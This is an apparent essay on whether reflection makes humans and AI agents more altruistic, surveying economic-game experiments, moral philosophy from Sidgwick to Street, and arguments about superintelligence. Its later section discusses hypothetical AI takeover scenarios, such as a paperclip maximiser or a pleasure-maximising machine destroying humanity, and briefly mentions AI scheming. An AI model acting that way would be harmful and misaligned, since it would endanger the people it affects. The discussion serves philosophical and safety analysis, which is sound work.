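# Does Reflection Make Agents More Altruistic? Evidence from Humans, Philosophy and Language Models

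## What reflection and altruism mean, and three predictions

Reflection is any process in which an agent reconsiders its choices, its values or its view of itself. Altruism is helping others for their sake, at some sacrifice to oneself. Moral philosophers have long asked whether more reflection brings more altruism. More recently, psychologists have tested this in experiments on people, and computer scientists have tested it on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

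The philosophical disagreement goes back to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, gives the textbook contrast. Humeans think that beliefs have to fit the world but desires do not, so learning more shows an agent how to get what it wants but gives it no reason to want anything else. Kantians think that some things are worth wanting and others are not, and that the desires of rational beings will eventually converge. This contrast covers most of the debate, though scholars of either philosopher would want to qualify it.

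Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's equally. They have often argued that reflection supports their view. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) describes the argument that ordinary moral views come from gut reactions that careful thought should lead people to abandon. Some experimental work points the other way. In a disputed 2012 study, from which Li and Shirado (2025) took the title of *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, people who decided quickly cooperated more than people who took their time.

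The question now also has practical importance. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that most high-stakes decisions should eventually be made by AI systems that sometimes change their priorities in response to moral argument. The proposal's conditions include strong evidence that the systems are not scheming and a trial period on low-stakes decisions. But it relies heavily on the expectation that reflection tends to have good results.

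### Three predictions

According to the benevolence hypothesis, sufficient reflection leads agents with different starting values towards impartial benevolence, which means giving equal weight to everyone's good, including their own and that of strangers. The strongest evidence for it would be selfish agents who become more generous to strangers after reflecting. Generous agents who become more generous would be much weaker evidence, since their original values would explain the change. Selfish agents who reflect at length and stay selfish count against the hypothesis, though a defender can always reply that they have not reflected enough. Convergence alone would not establish the hypothesis, because agents could converge on values that are not benevolent. The Oxford University Press essay raises the possibility that superintelligent agents might all arrive at the same values and that human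 beings might not matter under those values.

On the self-interest hypothesis, sufficient reflection leads agents to drop generous impulses that do not benefit them. In *Social dilemma cooperation (unlike Dictator Game giving) is intuitive*, the psychologist David Rand holds a version of this view, in which deliberation moves people towards whatever earns them most in their actual situation. Deliberation should therefore favour selfishness in a one-off anonymous encounter. If giving in such an encounter held steady or rose with reflection, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. It would also be evidence against the hypothesis if reflection reduced generosity that benefits the giver, because a calculating egoist should remain generous in that case.

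According to the starting-values hypothesis, reflection only makes an agent act more consistently on the values it already has. This fits with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) gives a reason to expect it. Someone who wants their football team to win has reason not to change that goal, since they might then side with the other team. The hypothesis predicts divergence, with the same reflective exercise making kind people kinder and selfish people more selfish. If people with opposed values all moved in the same direction, that would count against the hypothesis.

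The starting-values hypothesis can fit any result if the starting values are inferred from that result. A fair test therefore needs a measure of the agent's values taken beforehand, preferably from something other than the behaviour under test. It also needs subjects whose starting values differ. If everyone in an experiment begins with similar values and shifts the same way, reflection may push all agents in that direction, or the shift may depend on the values these subjects happened to share.

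### Four kinds of reflection

Deliberation means spending more time, or more reasoning steps, on a choice before making it. For example, a woman deliberates when a colleague asks her for a loan and she takes a night to think about it, without anyone telling her anything new. Moral argument means considering stated reasons for or against an act or a moral view. The woman engages in it when her brother tells her it is wrong to refuse money to someone in trouble if you can spare it, and she looks for a flaw in his claim.

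Self-examination means attending to oneself or changing one's view of what one is. The same woman keeps a diary and notices after a few weeks how many entries are about what other people think of her. Self-revision goes further, with the agent criticising and changing its own values or instructions. The woman decides that she has become stingy, dislikes it, and tries to become someone who lends without brooding.

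A result about one kind of reflection need not carry over to another, because they work on different things. Sleeping on a decision may change which existing motive a person acts on, but it adds no new premises. An argument adds premises that somebody chose. If people give more after reading an argument for giving, the cause may be the argument rather than the act of considering it, and a good argument for keeping the money might have been just as persuasive. People can examine themselves without facing a choice or considering a moral claim. Self-revision changes the standard by which a person will judge later choices. An experiment that gives some subjects ten seconds to decide and makes others wait is therefore poor evidence about the effects of years of self-criticism.

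In AI research, "reflection" can mean something much narrower. Li and Shirado test "reflection" by showing a model its own first answer, telling it to reflect and consider the outcomes, and asking again. This is deliberation, and so is their other technique, which requires the model to write a set number of reasoning steps before it decides.

### Altruism, giving and getting something back

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* calls an act altruistic in the weak sense if the good of someone else is at least part of the motive, and in the strong sense if the agent goes ahead despite expecting some loss of well-being. The three hypotheses differ over the strong sense. An act can have a purely altruistic motive and involve no loss, as when a man too ill to use his theatre ticket rings the box office so that somebody else can have it. Someone who returns a borrowed book on the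 promised day, simply because they promised, has a moral motive but not an altruistic one. So reflection could make people much more careful to keep promises without making them care more about anyone.

Motives are hard to identify because people who help may want the other person's good as an end in itself, or they may want thanks or relief from their own discomfort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes how the psychologist Daniel Batson tried to tell these motives apart. In a 1981 experiment, he and his colleagues had students watch what looked like a live transmission of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks, and then offered them the chance to take her place. Some could leave if they refused, while others would have had to watch eight more trials. Students who only wanted to stop feeling bad should have left if they could.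 But students who believed that Elaine shared their values and interests, which tends to produce empathy, remained willing to help even when they were free to leave. Inferring an altruistic motive from this result assumes that leaving would have ended the bad feeling and that the students thought it would.

Few experiments on reflection are this thorough. Most record only what a subject gives up and who gains. That is closer to what some social scientists call behavioural altruism, in which an agent gives something up to benefit others, with no foreseeable way to recover the loss, whatever the motive. "Giving" or "cooperation" is the accurate word for such results. Even the condition about recovering the loss can fail in the standard games.

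### The games

In the dictator game, one player (the dictator) divides a sum with a partner who has no say. In Li and Shirado's version, the dictator starts with 100 points and the partner with none. The dictator loses one point for each point the partner gains, so the total stays the same.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma increases the players' combined points. In the same researchers' version, two players start with 100 points each, and each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the points or give them to the other player, who receives double. Each ends with 200 if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other player with 300. Each player does better by keeping, whatever the other does (300 against 200, or 100 against nothing), but both do better if both give than if both keep.

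The public goods game extends this to groups. Each player keeps money or puts it in a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally, whoever paid in. With *n* players, an endowment *E* for each, a multiplier *r*, and a contribution *c* from each player, player *i* receives

$$\pi_i = E - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j, \qquad 1 < r < n$$

Each point in the pot returns only *r*/*n* of a point to its contributor, which is less than one because *r* is smaller than *n*, but it returns *r* points to the group, which is more than one. If the multiplier were below one, the group would lose points by contributing. If it were above *n*, contributors would get back more than they put in, and there would be no dilemma.

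Take four players with 100 points each and a pot that doubles, so that *r*/*n* is one half. A lone contributor of 100 ends with 100 − 100 + 50 = 50, while the other three end with 150 each. If all four contribute, the pot grows from 400 to 800 and each ends with 200. If none do, each stays at 100. From one player's point of view the whole game looks like this:

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing 100 | Payoff from keeping 100 |
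|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

In every row, contributing leaves the player with 50 fewer points. Yet *Action Being Character* reports that when players can contribute any fraction of their money, average contributions are usually between 40% and 60%. Players may contribute because they care about the others, because they think it is fair, or because they haven't worked out the table. The last possibility complicates research on deliberation. If extra thinking time lowers contributions, some players may have become less generous, but others may have understood the rules for the first time.

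Repetition changes the incentives. In a single round of a game like this one, the only equilibrium (an outcome from which no player gains by switching alone) is for nobody to contribute, as Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) explain in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*. Over many rounds with the same partner, each player can match what the other gave last time, so full contribution can also be an equilibrium, even among players who care only about their own earnings. In their experiment, pairs who played on equal terms for 20 rounds or more contributed about 70% of their money, a level that can be explained without altruism.

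Repetition alone creates no reason to give in a dictator game. If I hand you ten points today and you hand me ten tomorrow, I end up where I would have been had I kept them. As Rand points out, such giving can benefit the giver only through reputation, by changing how others treat them in later dealings where both sides can gain. An anonymous, one-off dictator game is therefore a cleaner measure than any repeated game of giving that leaves the giver worse off, though it still does not show why people give.

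### Impartial concern and willingness to harm

None of these games directly measures impartial benevolence. Kahane and colleagues observe that altruists need not be impartial. A person may risk their life for a drowning child but see no reason to give up an affluent lifestyle for distant strangers, and another may die for family or country.

Research on moral judgement long relied on sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a footbridge to save several others. Psychologists called the willingness to push "utilitarian". Kahane and colleagues argued that utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality in two ways. It permits harming an innocent person whenever that serves the greater good (instrumental harm), and it demands equal concern for everyone's well-being (impartial beneficence). They objected that the dilemmas measure only the first. Their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale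 measures the two separately by asking people how strongly they agree or disagree with nine statements, four on instrumental harm and five on impartial beneficence. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* reproduces statements from both parts. One of those on harm is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. One of those on impartial beneficence is that people are morally required to sacrifice a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life.

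In the general population, the two attitudes were independent of each other. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, and instrumental harm, rather than impartial beneficence, was associated with psychopathic traits. *Beyond Trolleyology* also recounts the team's finding that answers to sacrificial dilemmas correlated with attitudes to harm but had no reliable link with impartial concern. So even if reflection makes people more willing to push the man off the footbridge, that does not by itself support the benevolence hypothesis.

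In a sample of moral philosophers, by contrast, the two attitudes were strongly correlated. Years of reflection may have produced this pattern, or people who already held both views may have been more likely to take up moral philosophy. The correlation does not show which explanation is right.

In *Measuring Impartial Beneficence*, Mihailov (2021) argues that the scale's items on impartial concern do not identify utilitarians specifically, because Kantian ethics can accommodate these items too. This matters little for the benevolence hypothesis, which is about impartial concern under any moral theory. A bigger limitation here is that the scale measures agreement rather than behavior, and someone who agrees that one ought to give up a leg might not do it.

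### Language models as subjects

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. They then train it to give answers that people rate highly, which Li and Shirado think favours cooperative replies. A reasoning model is also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps influence the answer, but they may not be a complete or faithful record of the computation that produced it.

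## Sidgwick and the question whether reason requires concern for others

Selfishness might rest on a mistake that careful thought would eventually expose, which is one reason to expect reflection to make selfish agents benevolent. To find out what the mistake could be, philosophers need to consider a clear-headed egoist, and Henry Sidgwick described one in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Sidgwick's egoist estimates how much pleasure and pain each available action would bring him, as accurately as he can, and picks the one with the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain.

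Suppose such an egoist, Anna, can spare herself an hour of toothache by letting a stranger suffer a day of it. She has her facts right, nobody will ever find out, and she won't feel guilty. She lets the stranger suffer. Most people would call this wrong, but it is less clear whether she has made an error that she would recognise if she thought more about it.

Anna is also a rational egoist, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines as someone who holds that she ought to do something if, only if, and because it maximises her self-interest. Her critics can try to show that this theory is inconsistent or arbitrary. Someone who is selfish but has no opinion about what she ought to do is harder to argue with, because she has no theory to criticise.

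### Sidgwick's argument

Sidgwick looked for moral principles that still seem self-evident after careful reflection. "I ought to keep my promises" did not pass, because even if it is true it seemed to need support from something else. The principles that did pass form an argument, Sidgwick's case for what he called Rational Benevolence:

1. A person's good on the whole consists of the goods at different times in their life. The mere fact that one of these comes later is no reason to care about it less, though it may be less certain.
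2. Universal good consists, in the same way, of the goods of all beings that can feel.
3. From the point of view "of the Universe", no individual's good is more important than anyone else's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other.
4. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, as far as it can, and not only at some part of it.
5. So each person morally ought to regard anyone else's good as much as their own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know or bring about.

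This is impartial benevolence, but Sidgwick's version would disturb ordinary life less than one might fear, because he thought that people usually do the most good by concentrating on the few who are close to them. He also claimed, apparently without testing it, that a "plain man" would immediately say no if asked whether it could be right to pursue his own happiness when this would certainly sacrifice someone else's greater happiness.

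The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Anna can accept the third premise and agree that, from an impartial viewpoint, her toothache matters no more than the stranger's. She can still ask why she should make her choices from that viewpoint.

### The dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick saw this gap. If an egoist says that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed her to seek it, Sidgwick can reply that it can't be a more important part of the universal good than another person's equal happiness. But if she says only that her own happiness is the ultimate end for her, he admits that the argument has no premise to start from.

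In the concluding chapter of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick partly sides with the egoist. He writes that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and he does not see how anyone could prove that it should not be fundamental in settling a person's ultimate aim. He believed that someone could find Rational Benevolence self-evident and still think it irrational to sacrifice their own happiness. So after reflection he still held two principles, benevolence and self-interest, which sometimes conflict. Philosophers call this the dualism of practical reason.

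A God who rewarded duty would remove the conflict, because benevolence would then always be in one's own interest. Sidgwick looked for an intuition that duty is rewarded, but found none as clear as his moral intuitions. He concluded that where duty and self-interest conflict, practical reason would "cease to be a motive on either side", and the stronger set of non-rational impulses would decide. This is close to the starting-values hypothesis, since two people could follow his reasoning to the end and then act in opposite ways because one had more sympathy than the other.

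Some of Sidgwick's successors thought he had conceded too much. G. E. Moore, in the chapter "Hedonism" of *Principia Ethica* (1903), called Sidgwick's conclusion absurd and asked what an "ultimate rational end for himself" could be. Moore argued that to call something "my good" is to say that my having it is good, in which case everyone ought to promote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an easy reply. The egoist can drop the phrase "my good" and say that she ought to maximise her own happiness. Or she can agree with C. D. Broad that equally pleasant experiences are equally good whoever has them, and add that each person's proper concern is their own.

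The charge that egoism is arbitrary is more serious. Someone who said that we ought to maximise the welfare of blue-eyed people would have to explain why, and the charge is that Anna must likewise explain why she favours only herself. She can reply that "it will make me better off" does not lead people to ask why that matters, as "they have blue eyes" does. That is probably true of how people talk. But utilitarians also accept the facts that separate her from others, such as her own history and memories, and it is unclear how these facts show that her welfare should count for more. Anna therefore has no good proof of her position, but nobody has yet shown that it is contradictory.

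### Nagel on the future and other people

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel started from a claim most egoists accept, that a person's future pain gives her reasons to act now. If Anna learns that she will have a toothache next month, she has a reason to see a dentist now, even if she has no desire to go. Nagel argued that this is because the future is as real as the present, and that other people's pain gives her reasons in a similar way because they are as real as she is. In his view, someone who ignores those reasons is a solipsist in practice, unable to think of herself as just one person among many.

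Nagel distinguished subjective from objective reasons. A subjective reason refers back to the person who has it ("it would stop my pain"), while an objective reason does not ("it would stop someone's pain"). According to *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter of a book by the philosopher Adrian Piper, Nagel held that a genuine value gives everyone a reason to promote it, for one another as well as for themselves. He argued that Anna must be able to make the same practical judgements about herself impersonally, as one inhabitant of the world, that she makes in the first person, and that these judgements must still motivate her. Nagel thought subjective reasons stop motivating her when she takes the impersonal view, so only objective reasons are acceptable.

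Anna can reject this step. She can judge impersonally that everyone, including her, has a reason to relieve their own pain. This commits her to the reality of other people but gives her no reason to help them. Nagel claims that only impersonal judgements about objective reasons have motivational content. To assess this, Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* re-examines his further claim that making such a judgement includes accepting a justification for acting. Nagel later accepted that some reasons do refer back to the agent.

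*The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (2026) treats Nicholas Sturgeon's criticisms of Nagel's original argument as fatal and proposes a replacement. It argues that once we accept that other minds exist and have a sense of self too, the fact that an experience is *mine* adds no information that could generate a reason. Anna would deny this. She would find it harder to reject Nagel's simpler 1986 argument that pain gives us a reason to relieve it because of how it feels. Her toothache seems bad because it hurts, and the stranger's toothache hurts in the same way. To reject the argument, she has to say that it also matters whose pain it is, and she has little support for this beyond her own conviction.

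### Gewirth and Korsgaard on valuing one's own agency

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) tries to derive morality from what anyone must accept simply by acting. When Anna acts for a purpose, she regards the purpose as good, at least for her. She needs freedom and a basic level of well-being to pursue any purpose, so she must regard these as necessary goods. Gewirth argues that she must therefore claim a right to them, meaning that other people ought not to take them away. Her only ground for the claim is that she is an agent with purposes. Everyone else with purposes has the same ground, so she must grant them the same rights.

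Gewirth's argument is weakest at the step from needing freedom to having a right to it. Anna needs her freedom and will fight to keep it, but she doesn't have to think that others do anything wrong, or act against any reason of theirs, when they try to take it. Bernard Williams made this kind of objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). If Anna claims only that she has reason to protect her own freedom, then to be consistent she need only accept that others have reason to protect theirs. This position is coherent. To borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an egoist can think that a rival ought to take the last seat at a hockey game and still hope that the rival doesn't.

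Even a successful version would fall well short of benevolence. It would give Anna duties not to interfere with other people's freedom and well-being, and some duties to help, but it would not require her to give a stranger's happiness the same weight as her own.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard starts from the fact that a reflective agent can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. The agent then needs a reason to go ahead. Korsgaard thinks that people get their reasons from how they see themselves, for instance as a parent or a citizen. A person can give up most of these identities, but someone with none would have no reasons. People need such an identity because they are reflective agents. So anyone who values anything must, according to Korsgaard, value being a reflective agent, which she calls valuing one's humanity. If she is right, self-examination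 should lead people towards morality, because they would find that their ordinary commitments already depend on valuing humanity.

To show that Anna must value the stranger's humanity as well as her own, Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. If Anna is tormenting someone who begs her to stop, Korsgaard says, she can't help hearing the plea as a reason rather than mere noise. But Anna may understand why the other person wants her to stop without taking this as a reason for *her* to stop. Korsgaard needs Anna to take it as a reason for herself, and the comparison with language seems to show only that she would understand it. Anna could also reject an earlier step in the argument, that she has to value whatever makes her other values possible.

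### Parfit on times and persons

According to rational egoism, people should give equal weight to all the times in their lives. If Anna at thirty doesn't care whether she has a decent pension at seventy, on this view she should save for one anyway. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked what could justify this. The obvious answer is that only the amount of good matters, not when it comes. But then it shouldn't matter who receives the good either, which contradicts egoism.

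The alternative is to let Anna favour the present. According to what Parfit called the present-aim theory, people have most reason to do what best satisfies their present desires, so Anna need not save if she doesn't now care about her old age. Egoism can therefore be attacked from both sides, and Chappell says in *Parfit's Ethics* that it has to give way to a view that is either more objective or more subjective. Sidgwick had already written that if an egoist may ask why she should sacrifice her happiness for someone else's, she should also have to say why she should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one later.

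Anna could reply that all the moments of her life are hers, while the stranger's are not. That reply is not obviously less plausible than the intuition behind the objection. She could also give up egoism for the present-aim theory, which is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes the argument will make her benevolent. If what she wants now is her own comfort, she can keep pursuing it and only stop claiming that reason requires it. Parfit also argued against egoism on the separate ground that personal identity matters less than egoists suppose.

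Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) report in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* that Parfit eventually judged the argument from times and persons to have some force but not to be decisive. By then he favoured a middle position, on which self-interest and the impartial good both provide reasons and neither always outweighs the other. Suppose that after a shipwreck you can save either yourself or a stranger with a slightly longer life expectancy. Parfit thought you would have sufficient reason to save yourself, even if it was morally wrong. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that the stranger has even more to lose, so your reason looks stronger only from your own point of view. Parfit's position would probably still condemn Anna, who inflicts a day of pain to avoid an hour of it, but it would not require her to become impartial.

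### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may end up somewhere they never chose to go. In his account, people living in groups have to justify their conduct to one another. "Because it benefits me" will not satisfy the rest of the group, so they look for reasons that anyone in it could accept. Once they are used to seeing themselves as one member among many, they can also see their group as one among many, and it becomes harder to explain why outsiders' interests should count for less. Singer did not think this widening of concern was inevitable, because evolved attachments to self and kin work against it.

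Of these attempts, Singer's comes closest to a prediction, because it describes how reasoning might change people over generations. It is weaker as an argument addressed to Anna, because it applies to people who want to justify themselves, and she may not want to. Or she may justify herself in public and do as she likes in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that others will cooperate with an egoist who acts for long enough as though they matter, whether or not she means it. Anna might also stop extending her concern once it covers the group whose cooperation she needs.

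### Can an agent reflect without error and stay selfish?

An argument can give non-egoists good grounds to reject egoism but still fail to persuade an egoist. In *The Decline of Egoism*, Shaver finds most of the arguments that followed Sidgwick poor but defends one, which he calls the grounds objection. Its simplest version is that if a child will drown unless someone saves her, that seems to be a reason to save her, whether or not the rescuer benefits. An egoist has to deny this, and many people will find the denial incredible and reject egoism. But an egoist like Anna already denies it, so she learns nothing new from the objection.

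David Hume would not have expected her to, because he held that reason alone cannot give anyone an aim. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he called a desire unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it depends on a false belief or when the person picks the wrong means. He said it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to accept one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest discomfort. Hume's view allows a saint's generosity as much as Anna's selfishness, so it doesn't help an egoist who claims that reason supports her.

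Bernard Williams developed a more flexible version in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He argued that someone has a reason to do something only if they could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motives they already have. This deliberation includes imagination as well as calculation, so it can reveal motives the person did not know about. In a Henry James story that Williams used as an example, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has reason to join the army because his ancestors were all soldiers. If nothing in Owen's motives would lead him to join, even after full and accurate reflection, Williams thought the family's claim was false or a kind of bluff. Likewise, we may call Anna selfish or cruel, but we can't call her irrational unless something in her own motives favours helping the stranger. Korsgaard replied that this leaves the main question open, because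 every rational agent's motives might contain something that leads to morality, and whether they do depends on arguments like her own.

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a more extreme character, an ideally coherent Caligula whom Allan Gibbard had devised in a discussion of Korsgaard. This Caligula wants above all to make others suffer. He knows all the relevant non-moral facts, his values are fully consistent with one another, and no amount of reflection changes them. Street argues that reasons depend on an agent's own evaluative attitudes, so Caligula would have most reason to torture people. She tries to make this conclusion easier to accept by pointing out that he would be nothing like real human beings, who have attachments and conflicting feelings.

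Caligula is a serious problem for the view that consistency alone leads to benevolence. He is less of a problem for Sidgwick, who could say that Caligula has missed a self-evident truth, which is an error even if his beliefs are consistent. Street assumes there is no such truth when she describes him as making no mistakes. The thought experiment can show at most that a fully coherent sadist is conceivable, which is little evidence about how often real agents remain cruel after reflecting.

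### Does evolution discredit egoism?

In a 2012 paper, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried to break Sidgwick's tie using an argument from outside his own work. Hauskeller (2015) explains in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* that they were responding to Street, who had argued that natural selection shaped people's values according to what helped their ancestors reproduce. Street concluded that if moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, it would be a remarkable coincidence for this process to have led people to them.

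De Lazari-Radek and Singer used a narrower version of this argument against egoism. Looking after oneself usually helps one's genes spread, so people would be inclined to believe in egoism whether or not it was true, and the fact that it seems obvious is poor evidence for it. Sacrificing one's own interests to help strangers usually makes one's genes less likely to spread, so evolution can't explain why anyone finds universal benevolence self-evident, but reason might. The ability to reason evolved because it is useful in general, and it could also let people grasp moral truths that don't help their genes spread.

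One objection is that evolution does not favour egoism either, but concern for oneself and one's relatives. Crisp (2016) concluded in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* that egoism is no more and no less vulnerable to the evolutionary argument than impartial benevolence. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept the point about relatives but deny that the two views are equally far from what evolution would produce, because serving one's own interests normally increases fitness, while sacrificing them for strangers normally reduces it. They describe their argument as "persuasive but not decisive".

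Kahane (2014) gives a more damaging reply in *Evolution and Impartiality*. Universal benevolence requires people to treat everyone's good equally, but it does not specify what is good for anyone. Utilitarians add that suffering is bad and happiness is good. Yet few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution than the belief that pain is bad, since animals that enjoyed injury would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits the intuition behind egoism, it also discredits this belief, and utilitarians lose their account of what benevolence should promote. If they answer that reason shows clearly that pain is bad, whatever the belief's origin, egoists and devoted parents can say the same about their own convictions.

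The best reply is probably that we know pain is bad directly, by feeling it, so no account of the belief's origins could undermine it. Kahane objects that this is a quite different route to moral knowledge from the general power of reason on which de Lazari-Radek and Singer rely. He adds that knowing what pain is like may not be the same as knowing that it is objectively bad. The first objection is right, though utilitarians might be happy to take the different route. The second depends on the hard question of whether someone who has felt agony has anything left to ask about its badness.

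Crisp has since moved towards the utilitarian side. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) imagines one planet whose inhabitants are willing to sacrifice value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants put no special weight on their own good. He now finds the rationality of the first group more doubtful than that of the second. He also finds the ordinary idea of a self, on which egoism depends, less secure than he once did. But he thinks philosophers who disagree with equally competent colleagues, including himself, should suspend judgement. Long reflection weakened his confidence in egoism, though only as a theory.

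Even a successful evolutionary argument would remove only one support for egoism. Kahane points out that such arguments can undermine the justification for a belief but cannot show that the belief is false. Anna might give up her theory and stop saying that reason requires her to let the stranger suffer, but she could still prefer to do so.

### What the arguments would establish

If Sidgwick's fourth premise were true, or one of the later arguments worked, Anna ought to have taken the hour of toothache herself. This conclusion is about what she has reason to do. Singer and de Lazari-Radek distinguish normative reasons, which apply to people whatever they want, from motivating reasons, which require a desire, and their case for impartiality concerns the normative kind. To predict that Anna would act differently, one would also have to show that reflection would lead her to accept the argument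 and that accepting it would move her to act. Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgement motivates by itself.

If all these arguments failed, that would not refute the benevolence hypothesis either. Anna might think about the stranger's day of pain until she feels sorry for him, and help him for that reason, without finding any flaw in egoism.

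## Whether a highly intelligent agent would come to care about others

Unlike Anna, an artificial agent might be unable to feel sorry for anyone, so it is a cleaner test of what intelligence and reflection can do by themselves. Most of the debate concerns superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. If nobody could stop it, it might turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people. Optimists think that a machine intelligent enough to do this would also realise that it shouldn't.

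### The argument from moral truth

Their argument needs three premises:

1. A more intelligent agent discovers more moral truths.
2. Those truths require benevolence.
3. Accepting those truths moves an agent to act on them.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls a similar combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it holds but does not think anyone can rule it out.

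If there are moral truths, it would be odd for an agent that surpassed people at physics, law and psychology to be worse than them at ethics. According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If so, an agent could not easily lack moral understanding and keep the rest of its intelligence.

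But if moral realism is false, more intelligence could make an agent less likely to accept moral claims. Häggström compares them to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which intelligent agents tend not to believe because it isn't true. For a machine that wants only to win at the board game Go, "killing all humans has negative utility" may also be false if negative utility can only mean winning fewer games. So the premise about discovery depends on realism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the status of moral claims, accepted realism or leaned towards it.

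Moral truths might not require benevolence. Sidgwick found self-interest and universal benevolence equally rational and could not reconcile them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that neither philosophers nor the public agree on the best moral code, so nobody can tell how an agent that had found the correct one would behave. Häggström considers the possibility that the correct code is the Ten Commandments, which forbid murder but do not require weighing everyone's happiness equally.

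Impartial benevolence might not be good for humans either. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are unlikely to be the best design. Such a machine could fit the benevolence hypothesis and still kill everyone. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would convert almost the whole accessible universe but leave the Milky Way for us.

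The last premise relies on motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. In the same survey, 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism, its denial. If opinions on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists hold a weaker version of the view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and other motives can override the moral one.

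Dung grants strong internalism but argues that it still doesn't show that a superintelligence would act morally. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but have no inclination to act on it. A professor might, for example, write excellent papers on the duty to help the poor and give students sound advice, yet feel no inclination to help anyone. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist. They deny only that she sincerely judges that one ought to help, perhaps because they think she is using "ought" merely to report what other people call obligatory. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Strong internalism implies that its statement was not a genuine moral judgement, but doesn't rule out the killing.

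This reply works against internalists whose claim is about what counts as a moral judgement. Other internalists might say that nobody fully understands the badness of suffering unless it moves them. On that view, the professor lacks some knowledge, and a machine that knew everything would have to care. But a machine could be very good at engineering and strategy without that knowledge, so even on this view a highly intelligent machine might not care.

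### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

Intelligence might also make an agent kinder without revealing any moral truth to it. According to *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, the economist Scott Sumner thinks agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and he is cautiously optimistic that AI will continue the trend. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examined three ways this could happen: direct instrumental reasons to help others, lasting benevolent dispositions, and valuing human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that each was insufficient, or unlikely to arise in a highly intelligent AI unless people deliberately designed for it.

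Instrumental reasons to treat others well depend on what they can do in return. A shopkeeper who cheats loses customers, and a clever one will see this sooner. *LessWrong's Benevolence*, an encyclopedia article by Fox and other contributors, explains that benevolence towards humans is instrumentally useful only to an agent of roughly equal power. A superintelligence need not care about the rewards and punishments we could give it, so these instrumental reasons won't protect us from it.

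*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Lincoln Cannon, 2010) summarises and criticises a talk in which Fox used people's treatment of horses to illustrate the problem. Cannon objected that the animal rights movement is growing, although animals cannot reward anyone for joining it. That is a fair point about human beings, but they already had sympathy, so the spread of their concern to animals doesn't show that an agent without sympathy would acquire it.

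A lasting disposition is more robust than a new calculation each time. If traders can partly read one another's character, an honest trader will get deals that an opportunist misses. A selfish trader may then have a selfish reason to become honest, even knowing that he will later pass up chances to cheat. But this works only if other people can tell a real disposition from a fake one and have something the agent wants. People dealing with a superintelligence might meet neither condition. Even if they met both, the agent might need only a disposition to keep its bargains, which is much less than general benevolence.

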